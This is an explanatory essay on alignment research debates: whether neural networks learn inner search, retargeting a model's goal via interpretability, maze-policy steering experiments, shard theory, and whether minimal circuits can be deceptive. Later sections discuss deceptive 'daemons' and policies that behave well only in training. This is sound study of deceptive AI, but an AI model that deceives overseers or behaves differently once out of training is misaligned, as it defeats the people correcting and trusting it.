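Ivan Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that training is unlikely to favour search because search uses too much computation. He defined search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best one, which Demski calls selection, and he considered a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. In the comments, Wentworth said that by "search" he meant general problem solving, and that he would call listing possible actions and evaluating their consequences "brute force search".

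| Process | Search for Vendrov? | Search for Wentworth? |
|---|---|---|
| A* | Yes, it often evaluates millions of candidates | Yes, it accepts any start and end point |
| Gradient descent | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, it accepts a very broad class of objectives |
| Gauss–Jordan elimination | No, it calculates the answer directly | Unclear, since it solves only one kind of problem |
| Lookup table | No, it retrieves a stored answer | No, if it covers only a few problems |
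| Human planner | Hardly, since people may evaluate only a few dozen options | Yes, people can solve many kinds of problem |

Gauss–Jordan elimination solves sets of linear equations by combining them until each unknown is isolated. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, adding the equations gives 2x = 6, so x is 3 and y is 2. The method never tests a candidate answer. Vendrov took Wentworth's definition of search to include this method, but thought it strange to call it search.

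Another commenter objected that Wentworth's definition seemed to cover lookup tables and every other way of solving problems. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods that work for only a small number of problems. This rules out a book of chess openings, but an impossibly large table of answers would still qualify, as it does in the theorem about world models. A language model that carries out whatever task its prompt describes may also qualify. A system's ability to accept many goals is therefore weak evidence about how it works inside.

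Under Vendrov's definition, a search becomes less search-like as its heuristics improve, because it spends less time on bad candidates. He accepted this odd consequence, and observed that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action.

Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about what "search" means. If training produced a network that planned as people do, Vendrov could say it hardly searched, while Wentworth could say it did. Even if they agreed on the meaning, they would still disagree about whether training tends to produce one procedure that serves many goals. The 2019 definition, with its space of candidates and explicit objective, seems closer to Vendrov's, although Wentworth maintains that the arguments for mesa-optimization are about general problem solving.

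*Searching for Search* found no settled account of what search would look like in a language model. One difficulty is that a network may never represent the candidates an experimenter expects. Suppose there are about a million (2^20) shopping trips, and only one in 1,024 fits into a free hour. Noticing the free hour supplies 10 of the 20 bits needed to choose one trip, without evaluating any of them. Similarly, a chess-playing network might search through threats it has to deal with, and a researcher looking for lists of possible moves would miss this.

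The essay also warns about probes, which are simple predictors that researchers train to read information from a network's activations, the numbers it calculates for a particular input. A probe that seems to detect whether the king is safe may instead be detecting how many pieces are left. A failed probe rules out only the form of search it was designed to find. The essay concludes that researchers asking whether a system is doing search "don't really understand the question".

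### Writing in a new goal

Wentworth had already based a safety proposal on the idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", assumes that a model has developed a general-purpose internal search and has learned a concept close to what its designers want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends". Researchers would use interpretability tools, which analyse a network's inner workings, to find both, then write the concept into the search's goal slot.

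In the red-door mazes, a planner might have a slot that contains its concept of "red", which researchers could replace with its concept of "door". A set of reflexes that turn the agent toward red would have no such slot.

The method is attractive because researchers would set the mesa-objective directly, so it could no longer differ from the one they chose. They would still have to choose a good objective and express it in the model's own concepts. Wentworth expected they would need to repeat the edit during training, before a half-formed search became capable while it had the wrong goal. He didn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

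He also suggested that models may not be very dangerous if they have no retargetable search. Demski's point about mesa-controllers is a reason to doubt this, because a system that steers outcomes just as effectively without such search has the same consequences.

Finding the right concept may be hard too. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that a model's concepts for the things we care about may exist but be very fuzzy. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) adds that researchers would need to know which encoding inside the agent corresponds to the goal they want.

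In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that he thought the models that matter probably wouldn't perform retargetable search. He also preferred methods that still work with poor interpretability tools, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. One system could point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. A partial finding like that is useful in a debate, but it isn't enough to retarget a search.

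Shah doubted the assumption about search partly because a model can't compare anything like 10^100 plans. It might compare ten or a million, but most of the optimization would then come from generating good plans to compare. Finding a one-in-10^100 plan takes about 332 bits of optimization, and picking the best of a million random plans supplies only about 20. If the other 312 come from a plan generator tuned to the old goal, changing the standard for the final choice may achieve little.

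Wentworth answered that relaxation can generate heuristics for a new goal automatically. Shah distinguished two designs. If the whole network is one search with one goal, he saw no reason for training to keep its heuristics neutral between goals, since heuristics specific to that goal would make it more efficient. If search is a subroutine that the rest of the network calls with different subgoals, it isn't obvious which goal to replace. Wentworth had the subroutine in mind, and proposed replacing only the goal of the outermost call, so that the search could still generate subgoals. Shah agreed that this design was plausible, but still expected systems to be tuned mainly to their training domains.

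Shah also asked what the mesa-objective of such a subroutine would be. If its goal changes with every call, the subroutine has no fixed objective, and only the goal of the outermost call looks like a mesa-objective. A network could therefore contain the search that Wentworth predicts without clearly being a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense.

Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to question whether heuristics serve all goals equally well. Stockfish's search could in principle pursue any goal on the board, but its speed comes from estimates of which side is winning. If its goal were instead to maximize the highest number of pawns it has at any point in the game, those estimates would help little, and it would have to recalculate its tables of solved endgames. Wentworth accepted that specialization makes systems faster, but argued that most of the risk will come from general systems.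 The commenter replied that general systems are also much better at some tasks than others, so a retargeted model might lose out to models that kept their original goals.

Evan Murphy, who studies how interpretability could help with alignment, found the proposal promising but wasn't sure that developers who could read a model's goal could also rewrite it. They might instead have to restart training whenever they found the wrong goal, which he thought would be clumsier but could still achieve much of what retargeting is meant to achieve.

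### Steering a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known test on a trained network. Other researchers had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 corner of the maze. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

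The researchers ran the network in about 5,000 mazes with a fork between the way to the cheese and the way to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after accounting for the length of the path. A planner minimizing the number of steps would not use this distance.

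About halfway through, the network calculates 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with positive values near the cheese. To test what these 11 do, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, though they also have some other influence.

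Mini and colleagues then picked a spot in the maze and set the matching activation in a single channel to +5.5, changing one activation out of 32,768. The mouse often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the correct moves on the shortest path. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

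A score of 0.65 on a ten-step path means the mouse has just over a 1% chance of walking it without a wrong move, but it may still arrive after wandering, so these scores are not success rates. Edits worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, which suggests the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

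The team's first write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, appeared in March 2023. In the comments, one of the researchers guessed that edits would bring the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%, but hadn't measured this.

A commenter asked why the team described these channels as part of the mouse's motivation, when they might just encode its belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that motivations have to be built from simpler parts, and a signal that draws the mouse to a location is one of those parts. The commenter agreed, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent with complicated plans. One of the researchers also thought retargeting wasn't very practical for highly general AI, and was more interested in learning how training shapes motivations.

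The experiments are better evidence for a steerable heuristic than for a slot that accepts new goals. The channels accept a location, but nobody showed that they could accept a different kind of goal, such as finding the nearest dead end. A* finds its way to a new destination equally reliably in any direction, whereas the mouse is still drawn to the top right. Being able to edit the network's representation of the cheese doesn't show that the network compares paths.

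*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (June 2025) looked for goals in a more varied setting. It studied a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent has to survive, fight, gather materials and make tools, and many tasks require completing others first, so a planner with a goal slot should be useful.

The researchers trained probes to predict the agent's next achievement and the next item it would gather or make. The probes were accurate, but no more accurate than probes trained only on the game itself, so their accuracy isn't evidence that the agent stores a goal. The researchers also tried to steer the agent using what the probes had learned, but this didn't work.

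Changing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as killing cows or placing stone on water, while discouraging large changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to match the retrained copy's performance. Copying the weights for two goals at once usually produced an agent that pursued both.

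*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* interprets these weights as adjusting reflexes tied to particular goals, and finds no sign of long-range planning that could be redirected to a new goal. This seems the best reading, although the agent could still store a goal in a form that the probes couldn't detect. If the agent had a goal slot, researchers could write in a new goal without further training, but here they had to train the agent on each goal before they knew which weights to change.

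## The case that training favours heuristics over search

The compression argument compares programs by length and leaves out how much computation they use. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov argues that this omission makes the argument much weaker for neural networks, because a network has a fixed amount of computation and search uses a lot of it. A set of heuristics may take longer to describe than a search procedure but could give better answers with the same number of layers and operations.

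Vendrov gives bogosort as an extreme example of a short but slow program. It shuffles a list at random until the list is in order, and he thinks it is probably the shortest sorting program. For a list of 10 items, bogosort needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while a slightly longer program that inserts each item into its proper place needs at most 45 comparisons.

Vendrov suspects that people expect trained networks to search because they are used to human-written programs. Programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Training a network is a different problem, which he describes as adjusting a computation with, for example, at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. The best approximate solution within those limits might be a loose collection of heuristics,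 or something people have no good intuitions for.

### Counting the maze in operations

Suppose a maze is a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and the route through it has 100 junctions. A network that has memorized the turns reads 100 entries, while a path-finder that spreads out from the start may have to visit all 10,000 cells. Storing the turns for 400 such mazes takes ten times as many bits as storing the path-finder, but the path-finder may take 100 times as many operations to solve each maze.

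Ten thousand visits are still a tiny part of Vendrov's budget. The number of sequential steps is a tighter limit. If each layer extends the search by one cell, 50 layers can't find a path longer than 50 moves, and any route between opposite corners of this maze takes at least 198. Searching from both ends at once would only raise the limit to 100 moves.

A network could save layers by doing more work in parallel. It could record which cells are within one move of each other, combine these records to find which are within two moves, then four, and so on. Eight rounds would cover paths of up to 256 moves. But there are 100 million pairs of cells, so at one bit per pair the record would take 12.5 megabytes, 125 times the memory in Vendrov's example.

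The number of layers limits how large a search a network can do before it produces an output, but small searches still fit. For example, no shortest path in a maze of 7 by 7 cells is longer than 48 moves, so 50 layers are enough.

The limit in real models depends on what counts as a step. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps, such as written reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, one of Google's language models, when it processes a very long text. The bound counts sequential operations rather than layers, and each layer involves many of them. It can rule out computations that need more steps, but it isn't evidence that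 the model uses its available steps to search.

### When search is worth its cost

Vendrov acknowledged in the comments that gradient descent doesn't select for fast programs and only holds the available time and memory fixed. A network gains nothing by leaving layers idle, so training disfavours search only if another method would make better use of those layers.

Suppose a chess network can do a million operations per move. It could look at 1,000 positions and spend 1,000 operations judging each, or it could spend the whole million judging the current position. Which option produces better moves depends on the game. The fixed-computation argument shows that search uses computation that heuristics could use instead, which the compression argument left out, but it doesn't show that search is always the worse use of that computation.

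Vendrov himself thought that training might select for search in domains with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. Heuristics have no shortcuts to exploit there, so search takes little or no extra computation, and a preference for simplicity could lead training to favour it. Random mazes are therefore an unusually favourable case for search and a poor guide to tasks with more structure.

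Vendrov also made an exception for training methods with an information bottleneck like the genome. Current networks have many spare parameters, but he thought a bottleneck might appear if developers trained networks across many computers linked by slow connections.

The argument doesn't apply to control, because a network could steer by feedback, perhaps through a hierarchy of controllers, without comparing candidates. Vendrov's intuition is that, at a given level of capability, search is more brittle than control and more likely to fail catastrophically in new conditions, though he allows that both could be lethal in extremely capable systems. Even if he is right about search, training could still produce many systems of the kind Demski calls mesa-controllers.

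### Whether heuristics can do the same work

One commenter asked why a network had to be "pure search" or "no search". They expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to search much more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that there is a continuum and that networks might already do something like this. But he wouldn't call a network very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent and then acted, because most of the optimization would come from whatever had set up the starting point and the error signal.

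This answer is a reasonable way to classify the network, but it weakens the practical conclusion. A small search at the end of a long chain of heuristics could still decide between two very different actions. How much that matters depends on which actions the heuristics have already ruled out.

Another commenter thought anyone who doubts the importance of search should describe an algorithm that is about as capable as a human but doesn't search. People can build printing presses and steam engines without evolution first breeding better engineers through generations of trial and error, and the commenter didn't believe a bundle of heuristics could do this. Vendrov credited human success mainly to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge across generations. The commenter replied that culture and search can both be important. This seems right, since culture can pass on the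 design of a steam engine only after someone has worked it out.

Vendrov admitted he had only pointed vaguely toward hierarchical control as an alternative. His best example was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. He described it as superhuman in a very complex domain and thought it very unlikely that it evaluated many possibilities before acting. AlphaZero, by contrast, considers tens of thousands of positions before choosing a move.

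AlphaStar is decent evidence that a network can handle a complicated strategic game without a built-in search. It is weaker evidence that the network did not learn to search, because Vendrov judged from its general design and offered no analysis of its weights. It also doesn't fully meet the commenter's challenge, since playing one game well after an enormous amount of practice is different from inventing a machine.

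The two also disagreed about AlphaZero's policy network, which proposes moves without the tree search. The commenter considered it the clearest current example of a network that searches. Vendrov expected that it didn't search, but noted that it is trained to imitate the results of a search, so it might fail in similar ways. He then said that by "search" he roughly meant that a system behaves as if it were going through candidates, especially in unfamiliar conditions. A good enough imitation of search could pass that test, but the test in his essay concerns what happens inside the network.

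Wentworth's arguments partly changed Vendrov's mind. In a comment on Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Vendrov wrote that he now thought it substantially more likely that networks would learn algorithms like A*, despite the amount of computation they require. He was persuaded by the point that a system can generate heuristics for new problems by relaxing constraints. He thought the benefit of reusing search on subproblems was even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which can run the same procedure repeatedly. He still rejected the compression argument, because he believed training favours functions with a small norm, a measure of their size, over functions with short descriptions.

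Another commenter there, Thane Ruthenis, added that the world itself pushes systems toward general search. Agents often face new problems, so they can't have memorized the answers, and developers already avoid repeating training examples. This is a strong argument against memorization but a weaker one against heuristics that carry over to new cases, such as keeping one hand on the wall, which works in many mazes.

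### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, then a researcher at Conjecture, described a similar contrast in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer works out a solution to each problem when it meets it, as a chess program does when it searches a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer learns a function from many earlier problems and their solutions, then uses it to go straight from a new problem to an answer. In symbols, for a problem x:

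direct: answer(x) = the candidate y with the lowest loss L(x, y)

amortized: answer(x) = f(x, φ), where training has chosen the parameters φ to make the average loss on the training problems as low as possible

An "amortized" method spreads the computation used in training over many problems. Suppose solving a maze directly takes 10,000 operations, while a network takes 100 million operations to train and then 100 per maze. The network saves 9,900 operations on each maze, so it uses less computation overall after about 10,100 mazes. Amos's *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* explains that these methods exploit the structure that similar problems share, and can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem separately.

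However, an amortized chess program has to learn from millions of games and may do badly in positions unlike any in those games, while a direct one needs only the rules and enough computing time to play arbitrarily well. Millidge argues that amortized systems are more predictable and probably safer, because their behaviour should stay fairly close to what their training data contains.

A commenter gave an example in which a language model's developers have a second model that scores answers. They can generate many answers to each question and return the one with the highest score, which is direct optimization. They can also train the language model on the scores until its first answer is usually good, which amortizes the optimization. Both methods optimize for the same score, but only the first compares answers when someone asks a question.

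In Millidge's terms, ordinary training is amortized optimization, so the question is whether the learned function will contain a direct optimizer. That could happen if solving a problem directly is the best way to predict its solution. Millidge thought a powerful direct optimizer would be hard to fit inside a network, because the network's computation has a fixed length and no loops or branching. He was less confident of this for several passes in a row, because a language model can use the text it writes to carry information from one pass to the next.

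One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that networks without loops can compute a very wide range of functions. Another objected to treating amortized systems as safer and mentioning learned optimizers only in a postscript. If training can produce a direct optimizer, we can't predict much about how the finished network will behave from the fact that its training was amortized. This is a good objection to the safety claim, though the limits on computation that Millidge describes could still make such networks less common.

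Millidge expected advanced AI to rely mainly on amortization but also use search, although he was highly uncertain. AlphaGo already combined the two by using learned judgements to guide a tree search. People seem to combine them too, acting on autopilot in familiar tasks and planning when a problem is new and important. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) proposes an intermediate method in which models refine their solutions step by step, so training partly teaches them how to improve an answer.

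### Many drives instead of one objective

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed a related account called shard theory. It began as a theory of human values, which they describe as influences on a person's decisions, each activated by particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, and these become a lasting influence in similar situations. Turner and Pope call such an influence a shard.

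In the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on shard theory, Udell and Noosphere89 apply the term to artificial networks as well. An agent in a maze might have one shard that draws it toward a red object when it can see one, and another that draws it along unexplored corridors when it can't. Its route would depend on which shards were active and how strong they were. The agent need not judge every action by a single objective, so it might have no mesa-objective in the 2019 sense.

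Wentworth thought compactness probably rules out a spread of situation-specific drives, because they take much more space to describe than a search with a few simple objectives. This objection is much weaker if Vendrov is right that training favours short descriptions only weakly. Compactness may not favour a fixed objective anyway, since a network could use one short rule to produce different goals in different situations.

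In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* (2023), Millidge turns the theory into a testable claim. He interprets shards as loosely connected parts of a network, each of which produces a behaviour that training rewarded. A part becomes more active in situations similar to those where its behaviour earned reward, and the active parts compete to determine the output.

The main alternative to shard theory is what he calls "one big circuit", in which every reward slightly adjusts the whole network and no part corresponds to a particular behaviour. If shard theory is right, disabling one part should remove one behaviour and leave most of the others intact, whereas in one big circuit it should affect many more behaviours.

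Millidge considered the evidence mixed. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, each feature tends to depend on many features in earlier layers, which looks more like one big circuit. Researchers had found more separable circuits in transformers, but understood those networks less well. He knew of almost no studies of reasonably large networks trained by reinforcement learning, which are the networks shard theory mainly describes.

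Even clear evidence of shards wouldn't rule out search. As one commenter on Millidge's essay understood the theory, some shards trigger an action directly, such as licking a lollipop on seeing it. Others compete to influence a local optimization routine, which picks the output that best satisfies them. A network with shards of the second kind would have many drives and also search.

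## Whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive

Vendrov's argument is about networks that make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano had asked about a more extreme case, where a solution is chosen purely for using as little computation as possible. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves some problem, such as predicting his behaviour with a given accuracy, could be a daemon, which predicts well only as long as this serves its own ends. If so, even selecting purely for small computations wouldn't rule out deception.

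### Why the answer seemed to be no

Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones, however long they take to run. His intuition was that the problem came from "too much compute", and he suspected it would disappear if we selected only for computational efficiency.

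His main reason was that a daemon does unnecessary work. Suppose a circuit of 50,000 gates predicts someone's behaviour, and 5,000 of those gates compute whether predicting well is in the circuit's interest. On every input that counts towards its score, they output "yes". Replacing them with a constant "yes" leaves 45,000 gates that predict equally well, so the original circuit wasn't the smallest. The smaller circuit also can't decide to stop predicting well, because it lacks the gates that would make that decision.

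Another version of Christiano's intuition is that if a daemon solves the problem, some part of its computation does the solving, and that part is a smaller circuit. Both versions assume that the solving can be separated from the rest of the computation. This is easy to imagine when each is done by its own block of gates, but a circuit might use the same planning machinery to predict people and to pursue its own goals.

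He didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic training also favours simplicity. For example, many networks use the same weights in several places, which makes them shorter to describe without reducing how much they compute. He valued the question as practice for more important problems, since people have unusually strong intuitions about it. He would have been even more interested in a proof that minimal circuits can be daemons than in a proof that they can't. He would also have welcomed an argument that explained the worry about daemons and clearly didn't apply to minimal circuits, even if it proved nothing positive about them.

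### Undefined terms and tangled circuits

Christiano thought the most serious difficulty was understanding what the question meant. The word "problem" is fairly easy to make precise. In one definition from the discussion, a problem consists of a probability distribution over inputs and a function that scores each output between −1 and 1. A circuit solves the problem if its average score is at least zero, and the minimal circuit is the smallest one that does.

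"Daemon" is much harder to define. One commenter considered saying that a circuit contains a daemon if it does more optimization than the problem needs, but then found a counterexample in predicting a chess player who makes the best move 90% of the time and otherwise blunders at random. The smallest circuit that predicts 90% of the moves won't use gates to memorize the blunders, so it always predicts the best move. It therefore plays better chess than the player and would count as containing a daemon, although it seems to be just making a sensible prediction.

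Christiano expected better concepts to emerge from work on the problem, and thought it was often right to choose definitions that make a theorem provable. This is normal in mathematics, but a theorem about "daemons" would then need a further argument that the definition covers what people are worried about.

The other difficulty is that the parts of a circuit can be tangled together. In the extreme case, someone could obfuscate the daemon cryptographically, scrambling the circuit so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can feasibly work out how. The natural way to prove that daemons are never minimal is to give a method that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. Christiano pointed out that no efficient method can do this for an obfuscated daemon, which rules out most of the obvious proof strategies.

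It doesn't rule out a proof that a smaller circuit exists. One commenter suggested that every obfuscated circuit might have an unobfuscated version that is no larger. A proof would then only need to show how to shrink the unobfuscated versions, even if nobody could find them. The suggestion is reasonable because obfuscation usually adds gates, but someone would still have to find the argument for unobfuscated circuits.

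### Daemons that were already in the data

A later review of *Open question* credited it with leading to a useful distinction between upstream and downstream daemons. Roughly, an upstream daemon is an agent that already helps cause the data, so a circuit that predicts the data may have to reproduce it. For example, an accurate model of a con artist contains a deceptive agent, but the deception comes from the person being modeled and isn't a fault in the method that found the model. A downstream daemon arises in the solution, as a process that predicts well in order to achieve some other goal.

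Two counterexamples from the discussion put an agent in the data. In one, the task is to predict what Christiano would say if he had n steps to think, where n is an input that can be anything up to k. The straightforward circuit has k copies of a simulator, each of which advances him by one step, and a selector that picks his answer after step n. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always gives his answer after step k. If k is 1,001 and answers are 100 bits long, this saves about 300,000 gates, because the selector makes 1,000 two-way choices and each takes three gates per bit.

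The smaller circuit is wrong if Christiano changes his answer after step n. But suppose that, on every input that could appear in training, he commits to settling on an answer by step n and repeating it until step k. The smaller circuit then predicts him perfectly in training. On any other input he can use the extra steps to change his answer, so the output at step k may differ from his answer at step n.

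The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed the other counterexample. Suppose we play a series of games against an opponent and train a circuit to predict its moves. An accurate circuit already contains an adversary, but one could object that we trained it to model one. Kosoy therefore assumed that later games differ from the training games and that the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent simulates a different agent and plays its moves. The simulated agent looks for a strategy whose best reply is as easy as possible to exploit.

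In a simple game like rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who always plays rock in training teaches us to play paper, and can then beat us by switching to scissors. In a complicated game, the smallest circuit that predicts the training moves would contain the simulated agent and its search for a good trap. The circuit's predictions help us win throughout training, but following them makes us lose the later games.

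Both examples are evidence against the claim that minimal circuits are always harmless, but both need someone who knows about the training and prepares for it. Neither proves that its circuit is the smallest. In rock-paper-scissors, a circuit that always outputs "rock" is enough, and it contains no agent. Most importantly, the daemons in both examples are upstream. Christiano's intuition was about a circuit that adds its own reasoning about whether to perform well, and neither example has that.

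### The conjecture that minimal circuits don't search

In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that no minimal circuit can be a mesa-optimizer, whatever its objective. This extended their prediction that a penalty on running time makes learned search less likely. They called the conjecture speculative and applied it both to circuits with the fewest gates and to circuits with the least depth. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

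Demski initially held a similar view. He thought a minimal circuit would never search, but would store something like a compressed record of what a search had found. He took Kosoy's example to show that a circuit can follow the same policy as a searching agent without searching, which he considered "exactly as concerning". Kosoy replied that her circuit simulates an agent, and that if the agent searches, the circuit does too.

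A circuit can reproduce a program that runs for t steps using a number of gates roughly proportional to t², while a table of answers for every n-bit input needs about 2^n entries. Demski concluded from these sizes that minimal circuits would switch from searching to memorizing at about the point where search time grows exponentially with input length, since only faster searches would fit in a circuit smaller than the table.

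For example, a circuit might have to output, for any maze of 100 by 100 cells, each open or blocked, whether the exit can be reached. There are 2^10,000 such mazes, too many to list in a table. The circuit can instead mark the start, then mark every open cell next to a marked one, and repeat this second step 10,000 times. At five gates per cell in each round, it needs about 500 million gates.

The smallest circuit for this task therefore has at most 500 million gates, and can't be a table. It might not search, though, because a cleverer method that doesn't search might need even fewer gates. Computer scientists have strong evidence that finding the smallest circuit for a task is intractable in general, so we usually can't find it and check whether it searches. The marking procedure is also a borderline case of search, because it explores the maze systematically but doesn't score routes against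 an objective.

### Hubinger's reduction

Hubinger gave a more general argument, by reduction, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (September 2019). If the smallest circuit for some set of tasks works by learning, and the learning produces a deceptive result on one of the tasks, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

He describes each task T as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It has five parts:

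- X, a set of states
- A, a set of actions
- p(x), the probability of starting in state x
- P, the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- r, the reward for taking an action in a state

A policy π chooses an action in each state, and V_T(π) is its expected total reward in task T. C(π, x) is true if π behaves deceptively in state x. A policy counts as deceptive if C(π, x) is true for at least one state x.

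The argument then makes two assumptions. There is a set of tasks for which the smallest adequate circuit, π_learn, first searches for a good policy and then runs it. "Adequate" means that its average value across the tasks is at least some number B:

average of V_T(π_learn) over all tasks T ≥ B

There is also a task in the set, T_bad, on which π_learn finds and runs a deceptive policy.

Next, Hubinger merges all the tasks into a single process, T*. Its states are the disjoint union of the original sets of states, so each state belongs to exactly one task. If two tasks both contain the same chessboard position, T* treats it as two different states. The other parts follow from this:

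- In each state, the available actions and rewards are those of the task it belongs to.
- Within a task, moves have their original probabilities. The probability of moving from one task to another is zero.
- The process picks a task at random, with equal chances, and then picks a starting state as that task would. If there are M tasks, the probability of starting in state x of task T is p_T(x)/M.
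- The required value is again B.

Running a policy in T* amounts to drawing one of the original tasks at random and running the policy there. Its expected value is therefore the average of its values in the original tasks:

V_T*(π) = (1/M) × [V_T1(π) + V_T2(π) + … + V_TM(π)]

A circuit that scores 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 on three tasks has an average of 0.9, and its expected value in the merged process is also 0.9. If B = 0.9, the circuit is adequate for both the set of tasks and the merged process. Every circuit's average over the set equals its expected value in the merged process, so the same circuits are adequate for both, whatever the value of B. The smallest adequate circuit is therefore also the same, which makes π_learn the minimal circuit for T*.

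Finally, π_learn behaves deceptively in some state of T_bad. Every state of T_bad is also a state of T*, so the minimal circuit for T* is deceptive.

### What the reduction depends on

The proof is valid, but a commenter pointed out that it doesn't use any property of deception or the assumption that π_learn searches. Every step would still work if we replaced C with a test for whether a policy ever outputs the number 7. The proof only needs a smallest circuit for a set of tasks to fail the test on one of those tasks.

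The same commenter noted that the result also holds in reverse, because if a single task has a deceptive minimal circuit, then so does a set containing only that task. The question about one task is therefore equivalent to the question about a set of tasks. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, and explained that he had discussed search to make the assumptions plausible.

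The case for "yes" therefore rests on those assumptions. Hubinger defended the first by arguing that some tasks require learning. For example, a single input might be a set of labelled images and a new image to classify. He thought it quite plausible that the fastest way to handle all such inputs is to train a model on the labelled images and run it on the new one, since that is what people do. This is meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. He cited Ortega and colleagues, who argue that meta-learning can arise spontaneously when an agent has limited capacity, even if all its data comes from one source.

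He supported the second assumption with an argument about simplicity. If the circuit learns by looking for simple programs that fit the examples, it may find a short, powerful optimizer with a very simple objective. Many such optimizers would perform well because being selected would help them achieve their objectives, and most simple objectives are not the ones we want. A deceptive program has to spend time checking whether it is still in training, so a preference for speed should count against it. But a fast way to search for programs doesn't necessarily find fast programs, and the model the circuit finds doesn't have to be as small as possible, even though the circuit itself does.

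This argument may not carry over from unlimited programs to circuits. Christiano blamed the problem with simplicity on too much computation, and a model inside a small circuit has little, because every gate it runs on counts towards the circuit's size. This limits how elaborate a deceptive model can be, but may not rule one out. If one difficult task requires a million gates for running models, those gates are available for every task. A deceptive model could then use 300,000 of them on an easy task, where an honest one would use 200,000, without making the circuit larger.

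Hubinger's first assumption also conflicts with the conjecture from three months earlier, because a circuit that searches for a high-scoring policy is a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition. If any task set meets the assumption, the conjecture is false for circuits with the fewest gates.

"Deceptive" also has a broad meaning here. Hubinger says he really cares about whether a model generalizes badly enough to produce a malign failure, whether or not it plans to get through training. The test also has to be true in only one state, which the process might rarely or never reach. Because B is an average, the circuit can do badly on T_bad and still be adequate. With 1,000 tasks scored from 0 to 1, a complete failure on one lowers the average by only 0.001. The result may therefore cover circuits that just fail on a rare task, as well as the scheming agents that worry people most.

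### Learning or hard-coding

Shah questioned the assumption that the smallest circuit would learn. People use machine learning because they can't write a program that recognizes images directly. If they could, he argued, that program would be faster. A requirement to be fast should remove deception because deception takes extra computation, and it should replace a search with the search's result for the same reason. A circuit for several tasks could identify which task it faces and then run the best policy for it.

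Hubinger answered that a circuit has to contain all its stored policies at once. He agreed that a lookup table would probably be smallest for a few tasks, but every new task makes the table larger, while the size of a learner can stay constant. If each stored task takes 10,000 gates and a general learner takes 10 million, the table is smaller for fewer than 1,000 tasks and the learner is smaller for more than 1,000.

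The learner may be much larger than this in practice, because a circuit can't loop. If training adjusts 1,000 parameters 1,000 times, and each adjustment takes 1,000 gates, the circuit needs a billion gates and is smaller than the table only if there are more than 100,000 tasks. Some families of tasks are easily large enough. There are 2^100 ways to label 100 images "yes" or "no", and each labeling gives a different set of training data.

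Hubinger's own example was the task of finding the lowest point of any convex function, a bowl-shaped function with no separate valleys. He would be surprised if something like gradient descent weren't the fastest method that works for all convex functions. He thought it would be hard to do better even for a large finite collection of these functions, since finding the right answer in a huge lookup table also takes time.

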